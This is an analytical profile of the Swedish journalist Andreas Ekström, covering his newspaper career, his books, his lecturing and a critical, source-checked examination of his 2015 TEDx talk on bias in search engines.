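# Andreas Ekström: Swedish journalist, author and lecturer on digital culture

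## Who is Andreas Ekström, and what has he written?

Andreas Ekström (born 1975) is a Swedish journalist, author and lecturer who writes about what digital technology does to society. He has spent most of his career at Sydsvenskan, a daily newspaper in Malmö, in southern Sweden. In 2010 he published *Google-koden* ("The Google Code"), a book about Google. Abroad he is known mainly for a short talk on bias in search engines, which he gave in Oslo in 2015 at a TEDx event, a locally organised conference licensed by the American organisation TED. TED later put the talk on its own site. He grew up in Kungsbacka, on the west coast, and lives in Lund, according to *Våren 2026* (2026), the spring catalogue of his Swedish publisher, Weyler förlag. He is not the fish biologist of the same name.

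Speakers' bureaus, which hire out lecturers for events and write promotional biographies of them, wrote much of what is on the web about Ekström. AAE Speakers Bureau's *Andreas Ekstrom* is typical. It offers to pass a client's bid on to him and lists computer science and e-commerce among his topics, though his degree is in literature. These biographies are often the only source for a date, and their dates mostly agree, but their praise calls for more caution. Celebrity Speakers' *Andreas Ekström* (2026), for instance, credits him with "more than three decades" of studying technology and society. He took his first newspaper job in 1997, at most 29 years earlier, and the earliest sign of his interest in anything digital is a blog from 2003.

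### Newspapers and blogs

Speak Out UK's *Andreas Ekström* places Ekström's move into journalism after his bachelor's degree in literature at Lund University. An older page from A-Speakers, another speakers' bureau, describes him working much earlier as a child reporter on a children's news show. His adult career began in 1997 at Expressen, a Stockholm tabloid, where he was a layout editor and worked on the placement and size of stories on the page. He moved to Sydsvenskan as a reporter in 1998 and to Dagens Nyheter, the big Stockholm morning paper, in 2004.

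Those dates come from Motivational Speakers Agency. According to Buresund's *Andreas Ekström*, a biographical entry on a small book site, he was back at Sydsvenskan before the end of 2005, so he spent less than two years in Stockholm. The agency's account leaves out this return, which gives the impression that he stayed in Stockholm until he started lecturing.

At the time, Swedish newspapers were working out what to do about blogs. Buresund credits Ekström with being the first person to blog for Dagens Nyheter, in 2005, and with pushing Sydsvenskan to start its first blog later that year. Buresund's entry offers no evidence that he was the first at Dagens Nyheter, and such a claim is hard to verify. It is more believable that he was early, because he had kept a blog under his own name since 2003.

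The blog that drew real attention was "Hemliga pappan" (the Secret Dad), which he wrote anonymously for Sydsvenskan from August 2005 to May 2008. A book with the same title came out in 2006. Within weeks of the last posts, the blog was the subject of a bachelor's thesis in gender studies at Lund, *Fadern, Sonen och Partnern* ("The Father, the Son and the Partner"). Wilhelmsson (2008) studied the posts with discourse analysis, which examines how language constructs a picture of a person or thing, and grouped her findings under the three roles in the title.

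In Wilhelmsson's reading, the blogger portrays himself as present in all three roles, and as aware that society constructs gender roles and that a "daddy blog" has consequences. She also noted that he could be present because he had access to parental leave and could afford to take it. She drew partly on hegemonic masculinity, the sociologist Raewyn Connell's term for the version of manhood that a society treats as the standard. Wilhelmsson thought the blog might help form a new standard, the "Nurturing and Present" father, although research on how much time fathers spent at home showed that most men were far from it. She took the blog's wide public attention as a sign of that gap, reasoning that people wanted such fathers but seldom met one.

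The last step is the weakest. Newspaper blogs were new in 2005, and readers may have visited this one out of curiosity about the format or to guess who wrote it. Wilhelmsson also treats the blogger as a figure in a text, and her summary does not name Ekström; the identification comes from Buresund. Still, the thesis is one of the few accounts of his early work by someone with no commercial interest, and it shows that the blog had an audience well before he wrote about Google.

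None of this was technology journalism. Ekström blogged about journalism, media and copyright, and had a column in Journalisten, the Swedish journalists' trade magazine. But in Sweden in those years, writing about copyright meant writing about the internet. The file-sharing site The Pirate Bay had started there in 2003, and in 2009 a Stockholm court convicted the people behind it after a trial followed across the country. Meanwhile, Google influenced which newspaper articles people found, had taken much of the advertising that newspapers depended on, and was scanning library books despite authors' protests. A journalist who followed his own industry closely enough would have ended up writing about Google sooner or later.

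That is a reconstruction, but one of his remarks supports it: "Google is FINALLY realizing they are the editors of the world." The Celebrity Speakers bureau prints the remark on its site beside an undated interview from 2019 or later. Someone who began by laying out tabloid pages would probably see a ranked list of links as an editor's work and want to know who the editor was.

Asked in the same interview where the friction in digital life will come, he picks net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. He calls the term boring but the issue perhaps the most important in digital politics, because providers can make quick money by selling different levels of access. He doubts that a country can remain democratic without an open network. Like his concern about copyright, this is largely about who can reach the public and on what terms. He also explains why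 someone with his training should have a say. He argues that the past century went well because teachers, lawyers, artists, engineers and political leaders worked toward the same goals, but that technology has since sped up and left the other skills behind, bringing "great innovation – but less reflection". Sitra's *Andreas Ekström*, a speaker's page from the Finnish public innovation fund, describes his subject as the sociology of technology rather than the technology itself, which seems right.

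Ekström is still at Sydsvenskan. Raise the Bar, another bureau, describes him as a senior staff writer and columnist there. *Welcome Andreas Ekström*, a notice from Grand Agency, the literary agency that took him on before his 2026 book, calls him a columnist. In the Celebrity Speakers interview, he says the media may need fewer columns and opinions and more basic reporting, but that this doesn't happen because strong opinions get the clicks.

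### How many books?

Agencies credit Ekström with between six and ten books, and nearly all of these figures were correct when first written. Celebrity Speakers lists seven titles with years, and Cyber Security Speakers' *Andreas Ekström* adds two more, from 2020 and 2022. That makes nine, the number in A-Speakers' *Andreas Ekstrom*. The 2026 memoir makes ten, the number in Grand Agency's *Andreas Ekström*. The older A-Speakers page, which mentions an award from 2016 and nothing later, gives six, which was correct before *Att hitta* came out. Motivational Speakers Agency also gives six but mentions an award from 2019, so it must have copied an old figure.

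| Year | Title | In English | Who gives the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | *Ordlekar* | Wordplay | Celebrity Speakers |
| 2006 | *Hemliga pappan* | The Secret Dad | Celebrity Speakers |
| 2008 | *Lunds universum* | The Universe of Lund | Celebrity Speakers |
| 2010 | *Jag kräver att ni läser vaket och långsamt* | I Demand That You Read Alertly and Slowly | Celebrity Speakers |
| 2010 | *Google-koden* | The Google Code | Weyler förlag |
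| 2012 | *Främling* | Stranger | Celebrity Speakers |
| 2018 | *Att hitta* | On Finding | Weyler förlag |
| 2020 | *Gör nu bara exakt som jag säger!* | Now Just Do Exactly as I Say! | Cyber Security Speakers |
| 2022 | *Bekvämlighetens tyranni* | The Tyranny of Convenience | Cyber Security Speakers |
| 2026 | *Två pojkar* | Two Boys | Weyler förlag |

The publisher's dates are the most reliable. Celebrity Speakers dates *Att hitta* to 2019, a year late, so its other dates could be slightly off too. The books from 2020 and 2022 have the least support, just one bureau's page with pictures of the covers, but the totals of nine and ten books are correct only if both exist. Weyler förlag's catalogue lists *Att hitta* as the latest of his earlier books with the house, which suggests that he published those two with someone else.

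Ekström's early books fit his background as a literature graduate working at a regional paper. The 2008 book, judging by its title, is about Lund, where he studied and lives. *Jag kräver att ni läser vaket och långsamt* is a collection of conversations with authors. *Främling* is about the singer Carola Häggkvist and takes its name from the song that made her famous in Sweden in 1983. It came out two years after *Google-koden*, his book about Google, so he did not write only about technology after that.

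### *Google-koden*

The audiobook and e-book service BookBeat describes *Google-koden* with a quoted passage in which Ekström states his purpose. He begins by saying that the book came out of "love, love and fascination", not enmity. He then asks what happened in China, what is happening now in California, and what will happen in Sweden over the next few years.

Google has its headquarters in California, and Ekström's readers were in Sweden. In China, Google had opened a search service in 2006 and filtered its results to satisfy the government's censors. Early in 2010, after tracing an attack on its systems to China, it stopped filtering and sent its Chinese users to its Hong Kong site. Ekström's past tense probably refers to this change. China was the obvious case for anyone who wanted to test Google's principles, because a company whose stated mission was to make the world's information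 accessible to everyone had spent four years helping to hide some of it.

Behind the three questions is a fourth, which Ekström calls much more complicated in a philosophical sense: what is goodness? Google had raised it by repeating the motto "Don't be evil" as often as it could. Ekström finds the motto hard to translate and offers *Gör inte elaka grejer*, roughly "don't do mean stuff". *Elak* is a word for a child who pulls another's hair, so his translation sounds more like a rule for small children than a moral philosophy. Swedish has a stronger word for evil, *ond*, which he uses a few lines later.

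He reads the motto as an order that the company gives to its own people, and perhaps to the rest of the world. Google's leaders later confirmed the first part of this reading. Quartz's *What Google really means by “Don’t be evil”* prints an extract from *How Google Works*, in which the executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his co-author Jonathan Rosenberg wrote that the mantra "is not entirely what it seems", while insisting that it expressed a value that employees deeply felt. The extract is useful evidence of how Google used the phrase internally, but it is also the leaders' own account of their company, something Ekström had warned his readers about.

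His warning is the sharpest part of the passage. He grants Google a great deal, and wonders whether anyone in history has put a humanist vision more beautifully than the promise to make all the world's information searchable and usable. Google could be the best company in the world, in the moral sense, or the most evil one, and "we don't know" which. What we do know is that it is among the most skilful, not least at telling the story it wants to tell about itself. It has done this with such surgical precision, he writes, that the critical reflection which ought to follow such a triumph has not appeared. (The sales text then adds, outside the quotation marks, "Until now.")

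Ekström admires the product and the vision but criticizes the lack of scrutiny. Since journalists are supposed to scrutinize powerful companies, his own profession bears a fair share of the blame.

His claim that it was missing goes too far if applied to the whole world. American authors and publishers had been suing Google over its book scanning since 2005, and the European Commission opened a competition case against it the year the book came out. The claim is easier to accept about Sweden, where Google was mostly a free service that worked very well. His test also has a problem, because the facts about China cannot settle whether Google kept its promise if the definition of goodness is itself in question. One reader will conclude that the filtered service broke the promise, another that a censored search engine did Chinese users more good than none, and both can cite the same events. "We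 don't know" is an honest answer, but it leaves open what would count as knowing.

Motivational Speakers Agency calls the book "hugely popular in the Nordics", Celebrity Speakers and Sitra call it a bestseller, and Cyber Security Speakers says critics acclaimed it. None of them gives a sales figure or names a critic. Weyler förlag, which would know the sales, mentions only the book's title and year in its 2026 introduction of Ekström.

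### *Att hitta* and after

*Att hitta*, which Weyler förlag describes as a book of essays, followed eight years later. Agencies call it *On Finding* in English, but the Swedish verb *hitta* can also mean to know one's way around, as a local does in a town. Searching, as one does on Google, is a different verb, *söka*.

Weyler's notice gives only the genre of *On Finding*. The best indication of Ekström's thinking at the time is the Celebrity Speakers interview, which he gave when it was his newest book, though his answers may not reflect what the essays say. Asked whether Google holds too much data, he says the amount matters less than "the capacity to understand it", and that he would like Google to share its data with scientists as a way of giving something back. On journalism, he says he is more obsessed with looking for the right question than for the definitive answer. In both replies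 he values understanding above retrieval. The replies are also mild for a man whom speaker bureaus promote as a critic of the big technology companies, and close in spirit to the love he had professed for Google in 2010.

Cyber Security Speakers describes the theme of *Bekvämlighetens tyranni* ("The Tyranny of Convenience") as what society gives up for technological ease, and offers a lecture with the same title.

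With *Två pojkar* he left the subject. Weyler förlag published the book in April 2026 and presents it as a new step in his writing. It is a 139-page memoir in essay form about the death of his best friend, Henrik, in a road accident in 1987, when both boys were twelve. The narrator is waiting for a liver transplant that may never come, and decides that he cannot die without knowing what happened. According to Grand Agency's *Two Boys*, he investigates through witness statements, police reports and medical records, and the narrative moves between the hospital room and the road.

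The same page carries extracts, in English, from nine reviews. Therese Eriksson, in Sydsvenskan, called the book brilliant and was reminded of Joan Didion and Jenny Diski. Martina Montelius, in Göteborgs-Posten, found the tone light and almost conversational, and thought this was probably why it hits so hard. Lotta Lundberg, in Svenska Dagbladet, read it as a hopeful book. BTJ, which reviews new books for Swedish libraries, gave it four out of five and mentioned that Ekström tracks down the doctor who tried to save Henrik. Jonas F. Ludvigsson recommended it to patients and doctors in Läkartidningen, the Swedish medical weekly, and the newspaper Arbetet listed it among its best reads of the summer.

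Grand Agency sells the rights to the book and chose these extracts, so readers can't tell from them how warm the reviews were overall. Five of the nine extracts have cuts. Samuel Levander of Dagens Nyheter praises an "exemplary succinct account of the lower circles of hell of illness", but only of the book "at its best", and Maria Store of Ystads Allehanda uses the same qualification when she singles out the scenes of ordinary childhood. Reviewers tend to write that when they liked some parts less, and the agency's page leaves out whatever they said about those parts. Ekström has also worked for three of the papers, Sydsvenskan, Dagens Nyheter and Expressen, and the most glowing extract comes from the paper where he still has his column.

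## What did his 2015 talk claim about search engines, and does the argument hold?

Ekström argues in his nine-minute talk that an unbiased search result is "almost an impossibility". He supports this with a distinction between facts and knowledge and two stories about Google's image search. *The moral bias behind your search results*, a transcript on the subtitling site Amara, gives the full text. The phrase "moral bias" occurs only in the title and refers to the way search results reflect the value judgments of the people who build and correct the search engine. The editing history of the TEDxOslo upload has another title, "The myth of the unbiased search result", which is closer to what he says on stage.

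### Facts and knowledge

He opens the talk with a question he asks students whenever he visits a school: why do you Google? He says he always gets the same three answers. Some students say that it works, which is his own reason too. Others don't know of any alternatives, and he suggests that they Google "search engine". Inevitably, someone is certain that Google gives "the best, unbiased search result". He says that answer makes his skin curl, though he grants that this trust is a cornerstone of people's love for Google.

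Ekström wants people to ask, before any search, whether they are looking for an isolated fact. The capital of France and the composition of water are isolated facts with settled answers, so he says "Google away". But a person who asks why there is an Israeli-Palestinian conflict is looking for knowledge, which takes 10 or 20 or 100 true facts and a decision about which ones matter most. People decide differently depending on who they are, and this is where they start to argue and "to form society". In his view, they reach knowledge by filtering the facts through friends, family, coworkers and newspapers, and a search engine is little help with that.

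Two people can agree on every date and casualty figure in a conflict and still disagree about its cause. But the border between the two kinds of question is less clear than Ekström's examples suggest. "What is the capital of Israel?" has the same form as the question about France, but the answer depends on whom one asks. "Poor help" also seems harsh, since search engines lead people to newspapers, which he counts among the proper filters. And if who we are decides how we weigh facts, it is unclear what the "true, clean, objective knowledge" he mentions next would be. The most charitable reading is that arguing with people who weigh facts differently corrects some of our own bias, and that someone who reads only the top link misses that correction.

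### The two stories

Ekström then searches for pictures of Michelle Obama, then First Lady, and gets a nearly perfect page of photographs. He explains that Google looks mainly at a picture's caption and file name. In 2009 people exploited this by spreading a picture that distorted her face to look like a monkey's, with her name in the caption and file name, and got it among the first results. Such results are "self-cleansing", because Google keeps measuring relevance and a picture that people stop linking to will sink. But in Ekström's telling, Google didn't wait for that. It decided that the picture was racist and a bad result, wrote some code and cleaned it up manually. He doesn't mind, and he doesn't think anyone in the room does either.

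His other story is about Anders Behring Breivik, who on July 22, 2011 bombed government buildings in Oslo and then shot young people on the island of Utøya, killing almost 80 people in all. Ekström says the attack had a further step, as well prepared as the rest, in which Breivik "sat down and waited for the world to Google him". Nikke Lindqvist, a Stockholm web developer and expert in search engine optimization, saw this at once. He asked his readers to publish pictures of dog mess on sidewalks, with Breivik's name in the caption and file name, so that Google would treat them as pictures of the terrorist. Weeks later, the pictures appeared high in the results for people searching from Sweden, and Google did not remove them.

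Ekström sees no difference between the two cases. He says Google stepped in for Michelle Obama because she is honorable and stayed out for Breivik because he is despicable. He concludes that Google judged the two people, and that it is the only "power-player in the world" with the authority to do so.

### What Google did in 2009

Reports from the time contradict him on the central point. The picture first appeared on the blog buzzoverm.blogspot.com, and that copy vanished from Google's image results around November 18. A Google employee wrote on a help forum that the company removes results only when the page breaks its guidelines for webmasters, the law requires removal, or the webmaster asks for it, and not because of complaints or very poor taste. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Negative Search Result Michelle Obama, Should They Have?* (2009) could not tell which ground applied,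 and asked whether Google had acted only because Michelle Obama was the First Lady.

Google's Matt Cutts then said that the page had been serving malware and that he believed the images team had done a general sweep against malware. In Search Engine Land's *Google Removes Offensive Obama Image; Was It Justified?*, Matt McGee wrote that the same site still appeared in ordinary web results without a malware warning, and that Google might have been looking for an excuse. He also noted that Google's image search still showed the same picture from other sites.

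By November 23 the image was back at the top of the results, this time from a blog called Hot Girls. Google now bought an ad on its own results page, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Buys Search Ad For Offensive Michelle Obama Image Result* (2009) recorded. In the ad, Google agreed that the results could be offensive and linked to a letter explaining why it would not remove them. Google had a similar letter for the search term "jew". In an interview with WNYC Studios, Google spokesman Gabriel Stricker called such a notice a "house ad".

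Two days later the picture disappeared again, which may be how the story of a manual clean-up began. But a Google spokesperson told Boulton (2009), in *The Michelle Obama Google Bomb*, "We did not pull the image." *Blog Removes Offensive First Lady Image That Topped Google* (ABC News, 2009) reported that the manager of Hot Girls had taken it down and posted an apology in Chinese and broken English. In early January, Rediff (2010) reported that the picture was back at the top and that Google had refused to remove it, citing free expression.

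So Google posted a notice and declined to remove the picture. Only the first removal could support Ekström's argument. If malware was a pretext, someone at Google removed a copy because of what it showed. But a company that wanted the picture gone would hardly have left identical copies in its results, or refused to act a week later when the world's press was asking about it. Google also owned Blogger, which hosted both blogs, so it could have taken the picture down there.

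Even the existence of a "campaign" is uncertain. Boulton wrote that many experts suspected someone of gaming the algorithm. Martin Asser, a search specialist quoted in the BBC's *Michelle Obama racist image sparks Google apology* (2009), thought a flurry of mainly negative interest had sent the picture up the rankings. The Hot Girls apology blamed a program that published posts automatically. If Asser was right, people appalled by the picture caused much of the rise in the rankings that Ekström attributes to racists.

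Lindqvist's campaign is harder to check. Searches in English, Swedish and Norwegian turn up no independent report of it, and *Why do you Google?* (Angle Journal, 2016), Ekström's written version of the talk, repeats both stories without citing sources. Still, nothing about the story is implausible, since Lindqvist had the skills and Google's inaction fits what the company was saying that year.

### The argument without the contrast

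Ekström's reasoning from the two stories has four steps:

1. The two campaigns were alike in every way that matters.
2. Google undid one by hand and left the other alone.
3. Only a judgment about the two people can explain the difference.
4. The same goes for search in general, because behind every algorithm is a person with beliefs.

Step 2 is false, or at best true of one copy of the picture for a few days. As far as anyone can tell, Google left both pictures where they were, so there is no difference for step 3 to explain. This considerably weakens his argument, because the supposed contrast in how Google treated the two pictures is his only evidence that it sorts people into the honorable and the despicable.

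A third case from those years supports the same conclusion. Rick Santorum, a Republican presidential candidate, had made anti-gay comments in 2003, and the columnist Dan Savage retaliated with a site that gave his surname an obscene meaning. The site topped the search results for Santorum's name. In September 2011, weeks after the attacks in Norway, Santorum publicly called on Google to act. Stricker replied that Google removed content only in very limited cases, such as illegal material, according to ABC News' *Rick Santorum's 'Google Problem' Solves Itself* (2012). Google gave a First Lady and a well-known politician much the same answer, and it treated the terrorist the same way, though he presumably never asked it to act. A theory that explained the Santorum case by saying Google's staff disliked him would be flexible enough to fit any outcome.

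Even if Ekström had the facts right, steps 1 and 3 would be weak. The picture of Michelle Obama used an old racist comparison of Black people with apes, so it insulted far more people than her, while the dog mess insulted only Breivik. The Obama picture brought complaints and international news coverage, and it is hard to imagine anyone complaining on Breivik's behalf. It was also the first result for her name, whereas Ekström only says that the dog mess was "high up" in searches from Sweden. Any of these differences could lead a company to treat the cases differently without anyone there asking who was honorable.

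Google has since acted in a case that didn't involve a person it might like or dislike. In 2020, an image search for "Jewish baby stroller" returned pictures of gas barbecues, a reference to the Holocaust. Campaign Against Antisemitism's *Following discussions with CAA, Google acts to remove disgusting “Jewish baby stroller”* (2020) reports that Google took action after the group approached its contacts there. This happened eleven years after the Obama picture, so it is weak evidence of Google's policy in 2009, but it shows that hatred of a group can be enough for Google to intervene.

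None of this would make Google neutral, since deciding that racism outweighs free expression is also a moral judgment. But that judgment is about content and harm, and a company can write it down as a rule that outsiders can check. Ekström makes the more troubling claim that Google privately judged the people themselves, and he has no evidence for it.

Step 4 would fail even if the earlier steps were true. A manual intervention is evidence about the people who override an algorithm, not about the algorithm. By Ekström's account, the code behaved identically both times, relying on captions and file names. The unequal treatment began when staff intervened. A listener could reasonably conclude that Google should leave its code alone, which is nearly the opposite of the lesson he intends.

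The stories also fit poorly with the first half of the talk. What Michelle Obama looks like is close to an isolated fact, and Ekström calls the page of real photographs "more or less" perfect. The Israeli-Palestinian question would have been a much better test, but he drops it.

### A better argument for the same conclusion

Google's defense in 2009 supports Ekström's thesis better than the story he told. Google wrote in its letter to readers that the beliefs and preferences of the people who work there "do not determine or impact our search results". But its spokesman Scott Rubin, quoted in The Independent, said, "We have, in general, a bias toward free speech." People at Google valued free speech over sparing people a racist insult, and that preference helped keep the picture at the top. In the same letter, Google reserved the right to handle requests individually, so it knew that it had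 a choice, and its refusal to act was a moral judgment that affected a search result.

That still concerns a scandal, when someone has to decide, but most rankings come about with nobody watching. For these, the strongest support for Ekström's argument comes from *Did You Find It on the Internet?*, an essay by the ethicist Cansu Canca on the ethics of search rankings. Canca argues that a ranking always serves a goal, and that even if everyone accepts relevance as the goal, somebody must still define it. A person who types "corona vaccination" may want safety information, vaccination rates or a list of vaccinated celebrities. The same person might be equally satisfied with a sound explanation of vaccine safety or with well-presented anti-vaccine opinions, having no prior reason to tell them apart. Measuring user satisfaction can't settle which should come first, because users don't know what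 else they could have seen. The designer has to choose, and the choice matters because, according to figures Canca cites, 28.5% of Google users click the first result and fewer than 1% click anything on the second page.

Canca's main example is the image search for "professor". Women held 42% of tenured and tenure-track posts in the United States, but in May 2021 they made up only 20–22% of the pictures, up from 10–15% earlier. Aiming for accuracy would mean raising the share to 42%, or to some other number if the results should reflect the whole world, while aiming for equal representation would mean raising it to half. Ranking by what users click would reinforce their stereotypes, although it seems to respect their choices. These principles are all respectable but lead to different results, so any way of ranking the images involves a value judgment.

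This argument doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith or intervening in the results, and I find no good objection to it as long as it claims only that ranking involves value judgments.

The argument does not show that every ranking is biased in the sense that worries people. A student who calls Google unbiased may only mean that nobody has paid for the order of the results or rigged it for a political party. That can be true, and outsiders can test it. If every possible ranking counts as biased, we can no longer use the word to distinguish rigged rankings from honest ones.

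Canca's reasoning also exposes a gap in Ekström's remedy. Ekström tells "all believers in the faith of code" to identify their own personal bias and take responsibility. But an engineer who knows all of their own biases still has to choose between 42% and 50%. Canca asks for public debate about such trade-offs, which demands more than self-examination.

The end of Santorum's trouble illustrates how a general rule can contain a value judgment. The hostile site dropped in the rankings in early 2012, and Google said that it had taken no manual action. It had made 40 changes to its algorithm in February, and ABC News' *Santorum's Google Problem* (2012) suggested that one of them, which improved the identification of "official" pages, may have caused the drop. If so, Google didn't need to judge Santorum, only to decide that official pages deserve a high place. That decision favors what people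 publish about themselves over what their critics publish.

### Is there always a person?

Ekström's best-known line is that "behind every algorithm is always a person", whose beliefs no code can completely eradicate. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, faced a similar charge in Congress in December 2018, when Representative Zoe Lofgren asked why an image search for "idiot" returned pictures of Donald Trump. Pichai answered that Google ranks pages by more than 200 signals and has external raters evaluate the results against guidelines, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Google CEO explains why 'idiot' word search throws out images*. TheWrap's *Google CEO Explains Why Trump’s Photo Appears When You Search ‘Idiot’* quotes Lofgren as concluding that it was "not some little man, sitting behind the curtain".

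Both are partly right. When a ranking is learned from data, engineers choose what the system should predict, such as which result people will click or raters will prefer, but training, not the engineers, sets the weights that put one picture above another. People still pick the target, write the guidelines, rate the results, caption the pictures and click. But the results need not match what any of these people believe, so they can present professors as men even if no engineer thinks that professors are men.

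Sometimes the person behind a result doesn't work for the search engine. Canca recounts that in 2019 the picture in Wikipedia's entry for "professor" changed to one of the novelist Toni Morrison, which made her the first image on Google. A team at Google would not have found that cause by examining its own biases. Counting the pictures, as Canca did, is a better way to find this kind of skew.

AI-written answers are a harder case for Ekström's argument. Journalisten's *Googles AI hängde ut oskyldig läkare som brösttafsare*, a 2026 news report, describes how Google's AI wrongly identified an innocent doctor as having groped patients' breasts. The AI had used an article in the newspaper Skånska Dagbladet about a doctor who had lost their license. Most likely, nobody at Google had any opinion of the innocent doctor, whereas Ekström's 2015 analysis implies that somebody had evaluated them. His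 explanation in terms of personal beliefs therefore fails here, though his call to take responsibility still applies.

Google's 2009 defense that search engines reflect what is on the internet is weak when its own system has written the false sentence. Axel Andén makes a similar distinction in *AI-tjänsterna klarar sig inte utan journalistiken*, a 2026 editorial in Journalisten, where he says people should see AI services as content platforms, like Netflix or HBO, rather than as search engines.

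The talk's distinction between facts and knowledge has aged best. Search results about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict are ranked, but a reader can open several and notice that they disagree. An AI-written answer has already selected and weighed the facts, and it sounds as confident as an answer naming Paris as the capital of France. Sune Selsbæk-Reitz, an AI strategist and author interviewed in Journalisten's *När något är lätt att förstå tror vi också att det stämmer* (2026), sees a risk in how quickly generative AI produces clarity, because people tend to believe what is easy to understand. This is his opinion, not a measurement. An AI answer can also explain a disagreement more fully than ten links do, if the company that trains the model wants it to.

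## How did the talk change his work as a lecturer, and what does he now say about AI?

The Oslo talk seems to have changed where Ekström lectured more than how often. He was already a busy lecturer by 2015, and over the next five years or so he went from working in about ten countries to nearly thirty. By 2024 he had made AI his main subject, with a lecture called "Organic Intelligence". In an article under his own name, he warns that people stop learning when machines do the work.

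### Before and after Oslo

A timeline in Champions Speakers' *Andreas Ekström*, another bureau profile, dates his lecturing business to 2010, the year his book *Google-koden* came out. Karlstad University's *Speakers panel debate Thursday*, from 2024, calls him one of Sweden's most active lecturers of the past fifteen years, which is consistent with that date. Trend Hunter's *Andreas Ekström Keynotes* has an undated summary of a lecture on a subject close to the book's. In the lecture, he puts Google's share of internet searches at 89%, explains that search queries can reveal what to sell, where and when, and considers what could happen if Google exploited that knowledge. The summary covers data and market power but not the moral judgments of Google's staff.

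He gave his first TEDx talk in 2013 and the Oslo talk two years later. TED picked up only the second, on November 10, 2015, according to TheTVDB, a user-edited television database.

The best evidence of how his lecturing changed after the talk comes from two biographies on the A-Speakers site. The older one, which must date from between 2016 and 2018, credits him with well over 500 keynotes in more than ten countries, and the current one with more than 1,000 in 31 countries. So he gave the first 500 in six to eight years and roughly another 500 in the next eight to ten. Even allowing for the pandemic, he wasn't lecturing more often than before, unless "more than 1,000" is a big understatement. But the number of countries about tripled, and most of that growth came early. Celebrity Speakers already listed "close to 30 countries" when *Att hitta* was his latest book.

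These are round numbers from companies that sell his lectures, and they may not all count the same things. In 2026 Celebrity Speakers counted seminars and author events to reach its total of 1,000. Still, the bureaus have no obvious reason to make his early years look busier than his later ones, so the pattern is probably real.

The talk plausibly explains the foreign work, since it was in English and free to watch, and an organizer in another country could judge him in nine minutes. But he also had a new lecture to sell, "Seven Ways to Own the World", which premiered in 2016, according to London Speaker Bureau's *Andreas Ekström*. CSA Celebrity Speakers' *Speaker News* says he has given versions of it in 29 countries. Clients may have found him through the talk and then booked the lecture. The talk can't explain the 2010 book, the hundreds of Swedish engagements that probably preceded the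 talk, or why someone invited him to Oslo.

### Where he has spoken

His work abroad is easiest to confirm for 2019. On February 15, the American public radio network NPR featured him in *TED Radio Hour*, a program built around TED speakers. NPR introduced the segment, *Can We Solve For Bias In Tech?*, by asking who should be responsible for addressing bias in search engines. In his Oslo talk, he had assigned that responsibility to Google and everyone else who trusts in code. New Zealand's public broadcaster aired the same episode on March 31, as RNZ's *Bias And Perception* (2019) records.

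That year he also spoke in Cape Town at a conference run by Gartner, a technology advisory firm. ITWeb (2019), a South African technology publication, reported that he used the "seven ways" to frame the issues he expected to dominate digital debate over the next decade. Champions Speakers also lists a keynote that year at Fujitsu Forum, the Japanese technology company's conference.

In his interview with Celebrity Speakers, Ekström names net neutrality and digital identity as two of the seven in "Seven Ways to Own the World". He says our legal identity online will define us, and asks who will issue "our global passport". He also expects huge changes in finance, but says he needs more time to explain them. In all three areas, one company or government could gain power over everyone else.

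He was among the speakers for a session on change at a business administration conference in Karlstad, Sweden, on October 22–24, 2024, according to Karlstad University's *FEKIS 2024 Renewal and Democracy in a Disruptive World*. The Finnish fund Sitra lists him as a keynote speaker without naming the event or the date. In 2025 he spoke about the future of AI to an international audience of students at the EF Global Leadership Summit. This comes from a client's testimonial on London Speaker Bureau's page, which is better evidence that he spoke there than that the talk produced "genuine inspiration among all attendees".

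CSA Celebrity Speakers describes a lecture called "Because Sweden", in which he explains the success of Skype, Minecraft and Spotify. In it he also praises the Swedish welfare state, which let him stay at home with his children for more than two years and gave him a new liver, which the narrator of *Två pojkar* is still waiting for.

He also works as a moderator and stage interviewer, though this work is harder to document. Chefsnätverket Close (2019), a Swedish managers' network that lists him among its lecturers, says he has "a great habit of conducting interviews and seminars on stage", probably a clumsy translation of *stor vana*, which means long experience. Celebrity Speakers offers him as a moderator who can plan a full day with the client and oversee it, and mentions a background in stage and television production. It also says boards of directors use him as a "digital thought partner".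 Neither source names an event he moderated.

### How far the talk traveled

Chefsnätverket Close said in February 2019 that a million people had seen the talk. A copy of the talk's TED page, on a site that stopped updating on January 12, 2020, shows 1,550,129 views. As of 2026, Celebrity Speakers claims an audience of almost two million people. TED counts views, not people, so the number of viewers must be lower.

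If the first two figures are right, the talk gained half a million views in less than a year. The NPR broadcast could have brought in some of them, but the network more likely used an old or rounded number. The later slowdown is clearer, since the talk gained about 370,000 views a year up to January 2020 and, if it still has fewer than two million, roughly 70,000 a year since. Most of its views came before ChatGPT was released.

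The bureau's claim of more than 30 languages is plausible, because volunteers translate TED's talks. Amara lists Dominika Fonyiová as an editor of the Slovak subtitles, and the TED page has a Latvian version. TED also included the talk in *The influence of algorithms*, a playlist of seven talks that features Zeynep Tufekci on online advertising and Fei-Fei Li on teaching computers to understand pictures. Ekström's is the shortest. In December 2022 Sanjay Subbarao used the talk in a work on AI and search on Scalar, a publishing platform at the University of Southern California.

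A website of the Portuguese education ministry hosts *O viés moral por trás dos seus resultados de pesquisa*, a text version of Ekström's talk apparently uploaded in December 2024. The translator shortened the second half and made parts of it blunter. In Oslo, Ekström said that "an evaluation of a person takes place". The Portuguese text calls this a moral evaluation and adds that Google has the power to decide who deserves protection.

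It also repeats the story that Google manually cleaned up search results for Michelle Obama. A class could learn a lot from checking that story against news reports from 2009.

### The speaker of the year

In Stockholm on February 5, 2019, Ekström received the 2018 speaker award in the category for men, Chefsnätverket Close announced. Susanne Pettersson, an organizational change consultant, won the category for women the same evening, and there were also prizes for the best moderator and the breakthrough of the year. Speakers' bureaus often call Ekström "Sweden's Speaker of the Year in 2019", which overstates the prize because he won one of several categories.

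The organizer, the speakers' bureau Talarforum, calls the award the industry's big prize and says it wants to raise the status of the spoken word. The gala is also good publicity for the bureau. Svensk Damtidning's *Ord och inga visor på Berns salonger* (2017) covered an earlier gala as a celebrity party, where former prime minister Fredrik Reinfeldt collected an honorary award.

Before the 2018 gala, Talarforum wrote in *De kan bli Sveriges bästa talare* ("They Could Become Sweden's Best Speakers") that it picks the winners using a vote on its website, its own jury and customer evaluations. It did not say how much each counts. Chefsnätverket Close mentions only the audience's vote. The customer evaluations are the most informative because they come from people who paid for a lecture and heard it. A web vote favors speakers with many followers, and the jury works for a company that earns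 money by hiring out speakers.

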